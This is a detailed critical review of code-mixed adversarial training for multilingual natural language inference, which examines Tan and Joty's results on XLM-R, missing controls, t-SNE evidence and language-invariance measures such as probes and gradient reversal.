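CAT keeps the budget fixed by replacing repetitions of each example with varied versions of it. In an ordinary run, the model trains on each English example ten times. Under CAT, it trains on the original once and on nine versions that may each be different. This is sensible if the model would learn little from the later repetitions, but only a tenth of the training examples are guaranteed to be ordinary English.

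### Work outside the step count

The step count leaves out the initial attack, as well as translation and alignment. Bumblebee took 60 to 90 minutes on eight V100 graphics processors to attack the 5,010 test examples. The training set is 78 times as large, so attacking it at the same rate would take three to five days on the same hardware. Conventional adversarial training would also have to repeat the attack as the model changed. Like the inflection method, CAT avoids nearly all of this work by attacking only a small dataset.

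The translations for this experiment were already available. *The Cross-Lingual NLI Corpus (XNLI)*, by Conneau, Lample and colleagues, offers a download of the English training data machine-translated into the other languages of the test set. A developer with a different dataset would have to produce the translations. For $n=2$ and a dataset the size of MNLI, that means about 1.57 million sentence translations, since each example has two sentences and each sentence must be translated into two languages.

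The quality of the translations also matters. Conneau and colleagues measured BLEU scores of 49.3 for their English-to-French system and 15.8 for English to Arabic, so the mixed copies probably contain more errors in some languages than in others. For languages with little translated text, Tan and Joty suggest using translation systems trained without sentence pairs. Bumblebee lowered XLM-R base's score to 46.78% with such a system for French, compared with 49.00% with ordinary translations. A low score doesn't show that the translations were good, because bad translations may also cause the model to make errors.

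Tan and Joty call alignment the most computationally demanding step in making the copies. The encoder has to process both sentences of each of the 1.57 million pairs before the matching can begin. Tan and Joty (2021) explain in *Adversarial Polyglots*, the documentation for their code, that users can therefore run the alignment separately, save the results and load them later. The alignments don't depend on the classifier, so one set can be reused for any number of training runs, including runs with other models or values of $k$ and $\rho$. For someone who trains only one model, the preparation is still extra computation.

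### Short training schedules

Under the rule $k=E-1$, the amount of mixed data depends on the length of the ordinary schedule. Ten epochs is long for fine-tuning. Tan and Joty trained mBERT on the same data for two epochs, and XLM-R base on SQuAD for two. Singh, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *XLDA*, fine-tuned mBERT on XNLI's training data for three epochs, and *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) also used three for XNLI. The table shows how many mixed copies per example the rule would allow.

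| Ordinary schedule | Mixed copies per example | Share of mixed copies in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch | 0 | 0% |
| 2 epochs | 1 | 50% |
| 3 epochs | 2 | 67% |
| 10 epochs | 9 | 90% |

With a two-epoch schedule, CAT would train on one original and one mixed copy of each example. Any benefit that depends on seeing many variants of a sentence would probably shrink. A developer could make more copies, but training would then no longer match the standard step count.

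Adding no steps to the baseline is a weaker result if the baseline trains for longer than it needs to. *Myanmar XNLI* (2025) reports fine-tuning base-size models, including XLM-R, for a single epoch because further epochs did not improve accuracy. If one epoch is enough for ordinary fine-tuning, a ten-epoch CAT run matches a baseline that was ten times longer than necessary. Tan and Joty had some reason to train for longer, since their learning rate for XLM-R base was a tenth of the one they used for mBERT. A lower learning rate makes each update smaller, so training generally needs more steps. *mmBERT* (2025), which introduces a newer multilingual encoder, reports that the best number of epochs, out of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, varied by task.

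### Whether the copies are adversarial

Like the inflection method, CAT never checks whether the model misclassifies its altered copies. Tan and Joty acknowledge this and argue that making more copies makes it likely that some will be difficult for the model. In the random baseline, XLM-R base still classified 65.19% of the mixed test examples correctly, even though the mixing could use all fourteen embedded languages. CAT uses at most two per sentence, so the model would probably have classified most of its copies correctly too.

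CAT takes only its language weights from an attack, and it chooses which phrases to replace at random. It does not carry out the inner maximisation of the min-max objective. In a blog post about the work, Salesforce AI Research calls creating code-mixed input "an example of data augmentation", meaning that it enlarges a dataset with artificial variants. That term describes CAT's training data more accurately than "adversarial", which properly describes the attacks Polygloss and Bumblebee.

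XLDA, a data augmentation method, is a close precedent that uses no adversarial attack. Singh and colleagues replaced either the premise or the hypothesis with its translation, so that each pair contained two languages. When they trained mBERT for Hindi on pairs that were half Hindi and half German, validation accuracy rose from 67.3% to 70.6%. So mixing languages can help even without information about which mixtures fool the model.

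Their results also raise a doubt about CAT's weights. Bumblebee brought XLM-R base down to 38.54% when it mixed English with Swahili, but only to 55.76% with Turkish. Counting replacements in successful attacks will therefore tend to favour languages the model handles badly, and extra training in those languages may not help. Singh and colleagues found that Urdu, one of the weakest, was often the worst language to mix in and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on average. They mixed whole sentences instead of phrases, so the same may not hold for CAT. Tan and Joty did not compare their weights with a uniform choice of languages, which would have shown whether the attack contributes anything to the training.

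### Language counts from the test set

The language counts come from Bumblebee's attack on the XNLI test set, the same set Tan and Joty later used to evaluate CAT. The attack computes its loss from the correct test labels, so information from the test set reaches the training data. But as with the inflection counts, so few frequencies are very unlikely to have raised accuracy on unaltered sentences.

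The weights could matter slightly more for accuracy under attack, because they favour the languages that Bumblebee used most against the original model, and one of the later tests reuses those adversarial examples. So CAT trains on roughly the mix of languages that this test contains. A new attack on the finished model is a fairer test, though it may still favour the same languages.

Tan and Joty could easily have avoided the problem by counting languages in the attack they also ran with Bumblebee on XNLI's development set, which has 2,490 examples. The version in Salesforce's patent takes the counts from attacks on the training data. Attacking all of the training data would take days, but attacking a random sample of 5,000 examples would take about as long as the test-set attack and would not use the test labels.

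## Accuracy of code-mixed adversarial training on clean, cross-language and attacked tests

Tan and Joty evaluated CAT by fine-tuning three XLM-R base models for natural language inference. The first trained only on the English MNLI data, the second also trained on machine translations of it, and the third trained on CAT's code-mixed sentences. All three trained for about 60,000 steps with the same batch size and learning rate, so the length of training can't explain the differences in accuracy.

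The model trained on translations is the important comparison, because the translations CAT needs to build its mixed sentences might help even without mixing. For this baseline, a form of translate-train, Tan and Joty used every English example plus its translations into the two languages drawn for CAT. This makes about 1.18 million examples, so 60,000 steps amount to a little over three passes through the data.

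### The tests and the scores

All the tests use XNLI's test examples. The clean score is the average accuracy over fifteen languages, with both sentences of each pair in the same language. In the different-language test, the premise is in one language and the hypothesis in another, so the two sentences share few words.

The remaining tests use Bumblebee, the phrase-replacing attack. For one, Tan and Joty reused the adversarial examples Bumblebee had found against the English-only model. For the others, they ran a new attack on each trained model and varied the languages Bumblebee could insert. Swahili, Hindi and Urdu have the least pretraining data of the XNLI languages, and Filipino and Indonesian are not in XNLI at all.

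| Test | English only | Translate-train | CAT | CAT minus translate-train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 74.06 | 77.25 | 77.10 | −0.15 |
| Premise and hypothesis in different languages | 66.09 | 72.01 | 75.46 | +3.45 |
| Old adversarial examples | 3.53 | 29.44 | 50.21 | +20.77 |
| Fresh attack, Swahili | 38.54 | 50.53 | 58.58 | +8.05 |
| Fresh attack, Hindi and Urdu | 29.12 | 40.63 | 48.20 | +7.57 |
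| Fresh attack, all XNLI languages | 3.53 | 7.04 | 12.63 | +5.59 |
| Fresh attack, Filipino | 36.96 | 44.37 | 49.14 | +4.77 |
| Fresh attack, Indonesian and Filipino | 24.83 | 33.23 | 38.16 | +4.93 |

Tan and Joty also tried a domain-adversarial model, which reached only 51.86% on the clean test.

### The clean gain comes from the translations

On clean text, CAT beats the English-only model by 3.04 points and translate-train beats the English-only model by 3.19, so mixing added nothing here. In the abstract of a workshop version of the paper, Tan and Joty make the same comparison and call the 0.15-point loss negligible. The loss probably isn't real, since CAT scored slightly higher than translate-train on the development set (77.13% against 76.99%).

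The extra languages may not be the reason for the gain. Artetxe and colleagues translated the MNLI training data into Spanish or Finnish and then back into English, so the model still trained on English alone. The average accuracy of XLM-R large on the XNLI development set rose from 81.0% to 83.1% with Spanish as the intermediate language and 83.2% with Finnish. These gains are almost as large as the gain from training on the Finnish translation itself.

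Artetxe and colleagues traced much of this improvement to the proportions in which the model predicted the three labels. In languages other than English, the model trained on the original data predicted entailment for 27.0% of pairs and neutral for 37.8%, although each label is correct for a third. Adjusting the output layer to give the right proportions raised average accuracy to 82.4% without further training. Because the adjustment uses the label proportions of the evaluation data, it helps diagnose the problem but doesn't give a fair score. It accounts for more than half of the gain from back-translation without changing the encoder's representations.

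Tan and Joty had no back-translation baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 3-point clean gain has the same cause. CAT could also have lost accuracy on clean English text, since most of its training examples are mixed. Tan and Joty report only the average over all fifteen languages, which could hide such a loss.

In an earlier experiment, whole-sentence mixing did raise clean test accuracy, by an average of 2.8 points across fourteen languages. Singh and colleagues compared mBERT trained in each test language with mBERT trained on pairs that combined that language with others. But they selected the best languages to mix in separately for each test language, and each additional language brought more training data. CAT's setting is harder because it uses one model for all languages and a fixed number of steps.

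### Premise and hypothesis in different languages

K and colleagues introduced the different-language test with their small bilingual models, which they had fine-tuned on Fake-English (English in shifted characters). The Spanish model scored 78.5% when both sentences were in Fake-English and 70.9% when both were in Spanish, but 57.9% when only the hypothesis was in Spanish and 61.1% when only the premise was. If the model just understood Spanish less well, its mixed-language scores should fall between the two same-language scores. K and colleagues suggested that the model might be matching words or phrases between the two sentences, but left the question open.

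Tan and Joty built a version of the test with all fifteen XNLI languages, choosing the languages of each premise and hypothesis at random. The English-only model lost 7.97 points, translate-train lost 5.24 and CAT lost 1.64 compared with their clean scores. They concluded that the first two models probably rely heavily on lexical overlap, while CAT may use "deeper", less language-specific features.

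CAT's small drop is impressive, but the test closely resembles its training data, in which a premise might mix English with French while its hypothesis mixes English with Hindi. In ordinary translate-train, both sentences are in the same language. Some of CAT's 3.45-point advantage may therefore come from training on pairs like those in the test. Training on pairs of whole sentences in different languages, as in XLDA, would provide much the same exposure without mixing languages within a sentence. Artetxe and colleagues suspect that XLDA works by reducing the surface patterns that premise and hypothesis share, which is similar to Tan and Joty's explanation for CAT.

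Lost overlap also doesn't fully explain the results on different-language pairs. In the Hindi version of the test by K and colleagues, accuracy was 45.7% with the hypothesis in Hindi and 55.6% with the premise in Hindi. The other sentence was in Fake-English, which shares no characters with Hindi, so there was no overlap in either order that could explain the ten-point difference.

A model that uses shared words as evidence of entailment should predict entailment less often when those words are gone, and Artetxe and colleagues' label counts fit that pattern. But in two of the three Bumblebee examples that Tan and Joty print, the prediction changes from contradiction to entailment. In one, Bumblebee replaces "There are never any" with a Chinese phrase with the same meaning and leaves "aircraft arriving" in English. The model seems to have failed to detect the Chinese negation and relied on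 the remaining English words. A breakdown by label on the different-language test would show how common each kind of error is, but Tan and Joty report only overall accuracy.

Scores on pairs of sentences in different languages can also improve without mixed-language training. In *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning via Robust Training*, Huang, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) trained encoders to tolerate noise in their internal vectors, and found larger gains when the two sentences were in different languages than when they were in the same one.

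### Old and fresh attacks

CAT's largest lead over translate-train, almost 21 points, is on the old adversarial examples, which were tailored to the English-only model using Bumblebee. When Tan and Joty attacked each model directly with the same set of languages, CAT's accuracy fell from 50.21% to 12.63% and translate-train's fell from 29.44% to 7.04%, a loss of about three-quarters in both cases.

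CAT's language weights came from the attack on the test set, but the development-set results suggest that it did not gain from information about particular test sentences. It scored 52.32% on old adversarial examples made from the development set, slightly more than on those made from the test set.

Tan and Joty describe CAT as more than 1.7 times as robust as translate-train against the full attack. The ratio is correct, but both scores are well below chance. Out of 5,010 examples, CAT gets about 633 right and translate-train about 353, while random guessing would get about 1,670. CAT makes the attack somewhat less effective but does not come close to stopping it, and Tan and Joty acknowledge that a large gap remains between clean and robust accuracy.

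The attacks with one or two languages are more relevant to a service whose users mix English with one other language. CAT scored 58.58% against the attack with Swahili and 48.20% against the one with Hindi and Urdu, well above chance and about 8 points above translate-train. However, Bumblebee searches for the most damaging mixture instead of a typical one.

Tan and Joty propose accuracy under attack as a lower bound on accuracy with real code-mixed text, but they did not test CAT on such text. They asked bilingual speakers to write mixed versions of a few examples, but used these only to compare human mixing with Bumblebee's. They also left CAT out of their random-mixing test, which would have given a better idea of how much CAT helps when the mixing is not chosen to be the worst case.

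### Filipino and Indonesian

A model could do well under attack only because it has learned to handle the languages in its training data. To test whether CAT also helps with other languages, Tan and Joty attacked the models with Filipino and Indonesian, which belong to the Austronesian family, unlike any XNLI language. Neither language was in the fine-tuning data, but XLM-R's pretraining data included 3.1 gigabytes of Filipino text and 148.3 gigabytes of Indonesian.

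CAT improved on the English-only model by 12.18 points with Filipino and by 13.33 points with both languages, so it can't have learned only the vocabulary of its training languages. Comparison with Swahili gives a rough idea of how much of the gain carries over, because the English-only model did about as well on Swahili as on Filipino, and its pretraining data contained similarly little of each. Hindi and Urdu allow the same comparison for the two-language attack.

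| Languages in the attack | In the fine-tuning data | Gain from translate-train | Gain from CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | yes | +11.99 | +20.04 |
| Filipino | no | +7.41 | +12.18 |
| Hindi and Urdu | yes | +11.51 | +19.08 |
| Indonesian and Filipino | no | +8.40 | +13.33 |

CAT's gain with Filipino is 61% of its gain with Swahili, and its gain with Indonesian and Filipino is 70% of its gain with Hindi and Urdu. For translate-train, the figures are 62% and 73%. A good part of the improvement therefore seems specific to the languages used in training, but more than half carries over to new ones. Translate-train's gains carried over just as well as CAT's, so code-mixing isn't needed for the carry-over. CAT's advantage over translate-train shrank from about 8 points with familiar languages to about 5 with new ones.

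The comparison is only approximate because professional translators produced the Swahili, Hindi and Urdu sentences, while Tan and Joty used machine translation for the Filipino and Indonesian ones. Errors in the machine translations may have made the attack stronger.

Tan and Joty take the result as evidence that CAT encourages language-invariant representations. That is possible, but the test sentences closely resemble the training sentences even when the languages are new. Both have an English frame, and the same kind of alignment program chose which phrases to replace. A model could improve on both by making better use of the remaining English words and giving less weight to unfamiliar phrases. That improvement would carry over to Filipino even if the model didn't represent Filipino and English alike.

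Ordinary Filipino text would help separate these explanations, because it has no English words for the model to rely on. Tan and Joty had the data for this test, since they had machine-translated the entire XNLI test set into eighteen more languages, including Filipino and Indonesian, for their Polygloss experiments. However, they report only CAT's scores under attack in these two languages.

### Missing controls

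Tan and Joty say in the workshop abstract that their comparison controls for CAT's extra training data. Translate-train controls for access to translations, but not for variety. CAT's model is trained on up to 3.93 million different examples once each, while the translate-train model is trained on 1.18 million about three times each. Some of CAT's advantage could come from having fewer repeats. Translating every example into nine languages and training for one epoch would match CAT in the number of steps and different examples. The model would then be trained on more languages per example than under CAT, but no sentence would mix languages.

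With uniform language weights, CAT would be ordinary random mixing. One more run of 60,000 steps with those weights would have tested whether the attack adds anything, but the paper does not report one. The documentation that Tan and Joty published with their code covers only the attacks and how to generate mixed examples.

The nearest substitute is *Consistency Regularization for Cross-Lingual Fine-Tuning* (2021), which replaces words using bilingual dictionaries, without an attack, and also penalises inconsistent predictions. XNLI accuracy improved in every language, including by 2.2 points in Swahili and 5.4 in Urdu, which had no dictionaries. Random mixing could plausibly be enough, but the penalty may have produced some of the gain.

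Tan and Joty also give one score per trained model and don't report repeated runs with different random seeds. They averaged over five seeds only for the random-mixing attack. Wu and Dredze (2020), in *Do Explicit Alignments Robustly Improve Multilingual Encoders?*, give a sense of the likely variation. They fine-tuned XLM-R base on English MNLI five times, and its average XNLI accuracy over nine languages was 76.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If CAT and translate-train vary by the same amount, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The 0.15-point clean difference is then indistinguishable from noise, while the 3.45-point difference is almost five standard deviations.

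The variation could be larger on the harder tests. *Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer is Under-specified Optimization* (2022) argues that English training data don't determine a single solution, so models that do equally well in English can differ considerably in other languages. Training on many languages may reduce this problem for CAT and translate-train. Running several seeds would still be worthwhile, particularly for the Filipino results, where the advantage is under 5 points and depends on an attack tailored to one model.

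Wu and Dredze tested methods that explicitly align the vectors of translated words. Earlier methods of this kind had shown gains on XNLI with a single seed, but they showed no consistent improvement across five seeds and four tasks. With XLM-R base, none of the alignment methods Wu and Dredze tried, including their own, raised XNLI accuracy. Switching to XLM-R large raised it by 4 points.

Without any special training, XLM-R large scored 79.85% on Tan and Joty's clean test, 2.75 points more than the base model with CAT. Under the full attack it scored 8.18%, better than the base model with translate-train but worse than the 12.63% with CAT. A developer who cares only about ordinary text would therefore do better with the larger model, given enough computing power, while CAT still has an advantage against Bumblebee. Tan and Joty did not apply CAT to the larger model. The benefit there could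 be smaller because the model has fewer errors to correct, or larger because it can learn more from the mixed data.

### Only one task

Tan and Joty write that they ran the CAT experiments on natural language inference with XLM-R base "with no loss of generality", but they give no results for another task or model. Question answering would have been a natural second test, since mixed-language questions also caused serious errors in their own attack on XQuAD.

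Question-answering data is harder to alter than inference data because the correct answer is a specific span of the paragraph. When Singh and colleagues translated paragraphs and answers separately, they could find the translated answer in the translated paragraph for 70% of the Spanish examples but only 45% of the Russian ones. Even so, training on mixed-language examples raised mBERT's score on English SQuAD by 1.0%. CAT could avoid the problem by mixing only the questions, as Bumblebee did in the XQuAD attack, and leaving the paragraphs in English.

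XQuAD would also be less affected than XNLI by the quirks of translated text, because its translators worked on each question together with its paragraph, which kept the wording more consistent. When Artetxe and colleagues trained XLM-R large on English back-translated through another language, its average F1 on XQuAD changed from 79.0 to 79.5 through Spanish and 78.7 through Finnish, compared with gains of about 2 points on XNLI. Any gain from CAT on clean XQuAD would therefore be less likely to come from familiarity with translated text. With the usual two-epoch schedule on SQuAD, however, a step-matched version would have only one code-mixed copy of each question.

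## Whether code-mixed training makes representations language-invariant

CAT lost far less accuracy than the other models when premise and hypothesis were in different languages, and Tan and Joty take this as a sign of language invariance. Accuracy can rise for other reasons, so the claim needs evidence from the model's internal vectors. Tan and Joty's two-dimensional plots of those vectors show a real change, but they can't measure how much information about language remains.

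### The t-SNE plots

To make the plots, Tan and Joty ran every XNLI sentence separately through their fine-tuned XLM-R base models. For each sentence, they took the vector of the start-of-sentence marker from the layer just before the classification head. They then reduced these vectors to two dimensions with t-SNE and coloured the points by language.

With the English-only model, the Chinese, Hindi, Thai and Urdu sentences formed distinct clusters, which were even clearer when Tan and Joty averaged each sentence's vectors. With CAT, sentences from different languages mostly mixed. Tan and Joty reason that t-SNE could not separate the languages if the representation were fully invariant, so the amount of separation should indicate how much language-specific information is left.

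t-SNE tries to keep neighbours together. For each vector $x_i$, it turns the distances to all other vectors into probabilities of being a neighbour:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The width $\sigma_i$ adapts to how crowded the area around $x_i$ is. t-SNE averages $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$ and rescales the result to get one value $p_{ij}$ per pair. It computes corresponding values $q_{ij}$ for the points on the flat plot, then moves those points to minimize the mismatch $\sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$.

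Adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE plot unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction in the formula by the same factor, which cancels. Suppose the squared distance is 1 between sentences in the same language and 4 between sentences in different languages. Adding 100 to each gives 101 and 104, so the languages are barely separated, but the plot stays the same. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) use this property in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* to prove that the same perfectly clustered plot can come from data with strong clusters or almost none. They also built a weakly clustered counterpart to a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and the two plots were nearly indistinguishable.

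t-SNE can also hide clusters. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, give real datasets with strong clusters that t-SNE fails to display, even with careful tuning. Bergam and colleagues made two clusters disappear from a plot by adding a single point at the centre of the data.

The plots are better evidence about the English-only model than about CAT. t-SNE doesn't use the language labels, so if the points group by language, neighbouring vectors must tend to share a language. Mixed colours are much weaker evidence that the vectors have lost language information, because that information may lie in directions that have little effect on which vectors are neighbours.

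The comparison also has problems. Tan and Joty discuss only these two models and put the plots of the others in an appendix, so they don't say whether translate-train mixes the languages just as well. They also fine-tuned the models on sentence pairs but plotted single sentences, so the plots may not show what the model does with a premise and hypothesis together.

### Ordinary fine-tuning also mixes languages

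Language clusters can fade without any code-mixed data. In *On the Language-specificity of Multilingual BERT and the Impact of Fine-tuning*, Tanti, van der Plas and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned mBERT on English data only and measured how much language information it retained. The tasks were natural language inference and part-of-speech tagging, in which the model labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. They expected tagging to need more knowledge of individual languages.

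They measured language invariance with a language probe, a small classifier that predicts the language of a text from the encoder's vectors. They trained a single-layer probe on Wikipedia text in 33 languages without changing mBERT, then tested it on other Wikipedia text and on the task's test data, which covers 15 of those languages for the inference task.

Tanti and colleagues also tried two ways of forcing mBERT to discard language information during fine-tuning. Gradient reversal trains mBERT to increase a language classifier's error. Entropy maximisation alternates between an epoch of training the language classifier and an epoch in which mBERT learns the task while pushing the classifier's predictions towards equal probabilities for all languages. After each method, they trained a new probe from scratch. All scores in the table are macro F1, the unweighted mean of the per-class F1 scores.

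| Task and training | Task score | Language probe, task data | Language probe, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, mBERT unchanged | 51.2 | 78.3 | 59.3 |
| Tagging, ordinary fine-tuning | 59.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Tagging, gradient reversal | 53.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tagging, entropy maximisation | 56.8 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Inference, mBERT unchanged | 29.7 | 49.8 | 97.0 |
| Inference, ordinary fine-tuning | 66.3 | 39.2 | 97.2 |
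| Inference, gradient reversal | 62.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Inference, entropy maximisation | 62.1 | 3.4 | 54.3 |

They conclude that fine-tuning reorganises mBERT's limited capacity in favour of language-independent information, and that forcing out more language information doesn't help. The task scores fit this conclusion, because both methods did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on both tasks. On the inference task, the two methods scored almost the same, although the probe identified the language of Wikipedia text far better after entropy maximisation.

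The near-zero probe scores are less convincing. Guessing evenly among 33 languages would score about 3%, so a score of 0.3% means the probe gave nearly every word the same few labels. That could happen because the language information was gone or because the probe had failed to train. Tanti and colleagues chose the probe's settings to suit the task classifier, and after fine-tuning on tagging, the probe's learning rate was 0.1, a hundred times higher than before. For inference, the learning rate was the same before and after fine-tuning, and the Wikipedia score didn't fall.

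Tanti and colleagues also clustered the full vectors by distance and measured how well the clusters matched the languages, from 0% to 100%. On the inference data, the match fell from 35.1% to 6.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, but it was 18.8% with gradient reversal. Random clusters would match far less well, so the vectors must still have contained language information that the probe, at 1.3%, missed. The experiment therefore shows that these two training methods didn't help, but not what a model without language information would do.

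Their Wikipedia results show that representations can produce a mixed plot like CAT's and still contain almost complete information about language. After ordinary fine-tuning on inference, the clusters matched the languages by only 8.9%, and the t-SNE plot showed almost no grouping, yet the probe identified the language with an F1 of 97.2%.

### Training against a language classifier

Gradient reversal comes from *domain-adversarial neural networks* (DANN), which *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) introduced to help models work on a new kind of data. In the multilingual version, an encoder feeds both a task classifier and a language classifier, often called the discriminator. The discriminator is the "adversary" and the inputs stay unchanged, so this technique differs from the adversarial training that CAT extends.

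A gradient reversal layer sits between the encoder and the discriminator. In the forward computation, it passes the vectors on unchanged. In the backward computation, it flips the sign of the gradient. The discriminator therefore learns to identify languages as usual, while the encoder's parameters $\theta_F$ change by

$$\theta_F \leftarrow \theta_F - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial \theta_F} - \lambda\frac{\partial L_{\text{lang}}}{\partial \theta_F}\right)$$

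where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L_{\text{task}}$ and $L_{\text{lang}}$ are the losses of the two classifiers, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reversal. Each update moves the encoder towards a lower task loss and a higher language loss. If this works, the encoder ends up with vectors that are useful for the task but that the discriminator can't sort by language.

Tanti and colleagues point out that this goal, which they call language confusion, is weaker than language invariance, which they call language neutrality. Language confusion only requires that a classifier can't identify the language from the vectors. For example, an encoder might put English sentences about cats where it puts French sentences about dogs, and English sentences about dogs where it puts French sentences about cats. The two languages would then fill the same region, and a classifier couldn't tell them apart,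 but no sentence would be near its translation.

### Why DANN did so badly against CAT

DANN performed poorly in Tan and Joty's comparison. Its clean accuracy was 51.86%, against 74.06% for the English-only model and 77.10% for CAT. On pairs in different languages it scored 35.10%, barely above guessing, against 75.46% for CAT. Tan and Joty write that DANN improved robustness to the old adversarial examples, where it scored 33.45% and the English-only model scored 3.53%. But random guessing would do about as well on those examples, which were tailored to the English-only model.

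One explanation is poor tuning. Tan and Joty trained all the models with the hyperparameters from their ordinary fine-tuning runs, which had no discriminator to balance against the task. The 22-point loss is also much larger than in other experiments. On the same task, Tanti and colleagues lost about 4 points of F1 with gradient reversal after trying a random 20 of the 576 possible combinations of settings. The combination they selected had the lowest available $\lambda$, 0.1, and trained mBERT at a tenth of the learning rate used for ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that the method is sensitive to its settings and works best here when the discriminator has little influence.

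The other explanation is that forcing invariance is harmful in itself. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves that a model can have invariant representations and low error on its training domain and still fail elsewhere, because the representations can match the wrong classes. If the encoder places Urdu entailments where English contradictions lie, and Urdu contradictions where English entailments lie, the two languages overlap perfectly and the discriminator can't distinguish them. A classifier trained on English then mislabels these Urdu pairs.

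The paper also proves a trade-off when the languages have different proportions of each label. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) restates this as a bound on error. If a fully invariant model makes no errors on the source data, its error on the target data is at least half the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two label distributions, a measure of how much they differ. Suppose 80% of English pairs but only 20% of Hindi pairs were entailments. A model with identical distributions of vectors in both languages would predict entailment equally often in both, so it would make errors in at least one. This trade-off can't explain DANN's failure on XNLI, where the labels are balanced in every language and the bound is zero.

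Mismatched classes remain possible. Scores for each language would help test for them, but Tan and Joty don't report these. If DANN's accuracy was also low in English, it probably didn't learn the task. If its accuracy was high in English and low elsewhere, mismatched classes would be more likely.

Poor tuning seems to explain most of the loss better, since the loss was much smaller in a tuned experiment. DANN may also not have become invariant at all. An invariant model should lose little accuracy when premise and hypothesis are in different languages, but DANN fell almost 17 points below its clean accuracy, twice the drop of the English-only model. Its failure is therefore weak evidence against invariance as a goal, and CAT's lead over it does little to support code-mixing.

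### Where discriminators helped

Discriminators have raised scores in other experiments, mostly by small amounts. In *Multilingual Transfer Learning for QA Using Translation as Data Augmentation*, Bornea, Pan and colleagues (2021) trained mBERT to answer questions from SQuAD. They translated the questions into five other languages, which made the dataset six times as large. They then added a discriminator to identify each question's language, and trained mBERT to make the discriminator's predictions as even as possible across the languages.

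They tested the models on two multilingual datasets, MLQA and TyDiQA. MLQA includes questions in one language about passages in another. In a third experiment, *Romanian Multiword Expression Detection Using Multilingual Adversarial Training and Lateral Inhibition* (Avram, Barbu Mititelu and Cercel, 2023) trained models to find verbal expressions such as idioms, using gradient reversal and data in 14 languages. It focused mainly on expressions that were absent from the training data. The table compares F1 scores with and without a discriminator. Single-language training means English for question answering and Romanian for expressions.

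| Test and model | Single-language training | Multilingual training | With discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLQA, all language combinations, mBERT | 51.7 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| MLQA, question and passage in one language, mBERT | 61.7 | 64.9 | 65.2 |
| TyDiQA, mBERT | 60.8 | 64.3 | 65.2 |
| Unseen Romanian expressions, mBERT | 48.86 | 48.99 | 50.85 |
| Unseen Romanian expressions, XLM-R | 56.61 | 58.16 | 59.09 |
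| All Romanian expressions, mBERT | 90.25 | 89.88 | 89.63 |
| All Romanian expressions, XLM-R | 91.09 | 91.87 | 91.12 |

On MLQA with all language combinations, the translated questions account for 9.2 of the 9.5 points gained over English-only training, and the discriminator adds the other 0.3. On TyDiQA, the discriminator adds 0.9. Bornea and colleagues did better by training mBERT to give the same answer to a question and its translation, which scored 61.8 on all MLQA combinations. Adding a loss that pulled the vectors of the two questions together raised this only to 61.9. That loss targets language neutrality directly, so its small effect suggests either that the vectors were already close or that bringing them closer hardly mattered for the answers.

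For Romanian, the discriminator improved the score on unseen expressions but slightly reduced the score on all expressions. Avram and colleagues report that XLM-R improved by about 2.7 points, but this figure compares training on Romanian alone with multilingual training that adds both the discriminator and an extra layer designed to suppress some of the model's activations. The discriminator alone adds 0.93 points over the same multilingual training without it. RoBERT, which was pretrained only on Romanian, scored higher still, at 60.56.

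*UniBERT* (Avram, Lupaşcu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea during pretraining to three small encoders, with 19, 39 and 87 million parameters, using Wikipedia text in 107 languages. Each encoder learned to fill in masked words, imitate mBERT's predictions and mislead a language discriminator. Fine-tuning on all languages together, rather than on each separately, raised UniBERT's scores by an average of 7.72% in relative terms, compared with 1.17% for four existing encoders, and the difference was statistically significant ($p=0.0181$).

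The UniBERT paper credits much of this difference to the discriminator, but it has no version of UniBERT without one. The UniBERT models are also smaller than the other four models, and small models may simply gain more from extra data. Even after joint training, the largest UniBERT scored 65.69 on XNLI, below the 67.74 of a compressed mBERT and the 79.04 of XLM-R base. The result shows that small models benefit from joint training, but the benefit can't be attributed to language invariance.

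In the experiments with a proper baseline, the discriminator's effect ranges from a loss of 0.75 points to a gain of 1.86. None of these results resembles DANN's collapse in the CAT comparison, which again suggests that DANN was poorly tuned there. In question answering, the discriminator's gains are small compared with those from the translated questions.

### Better measures of language invariance

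Tan and Joty note that researchers commonly measure language independence by retrieval, but they treat it instead as the ability to handle code-mixed text. This makes the claim about CAT partly circular, since a model trained on code-mixed text will handle such text better whether or not its vectors are language-invariant. Three measures would test the vectors more directly.

**Language probes** measure how easily a classifier can identify a text's language from its vectors. The probe needs its own settings and must be trained on the final vectors, because a probe trained on earlier vectors can fail even when the language information remains. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) estimated the directions in which language models' vectors differ between languages, then removed them. In three of four models, a probe trained before the removal fell to between 24.3% and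 35.7% accuracy at the layers they singled out, but a probe trained after the removal stayed above 99.7% in every setting they tested.

Probes can also differ in what they detect. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) uses both a linear probe and a nearest-neighbour classifier with 256 neighbours. The nearest-neighbour classifier depends on vectors from the same language lying close together, while the linear probe needs only a plane that separates the languages. Using both on CAT would show whether its vectors resemble those in the Wikipedia test, where languages barely clustered but were easy to separate.

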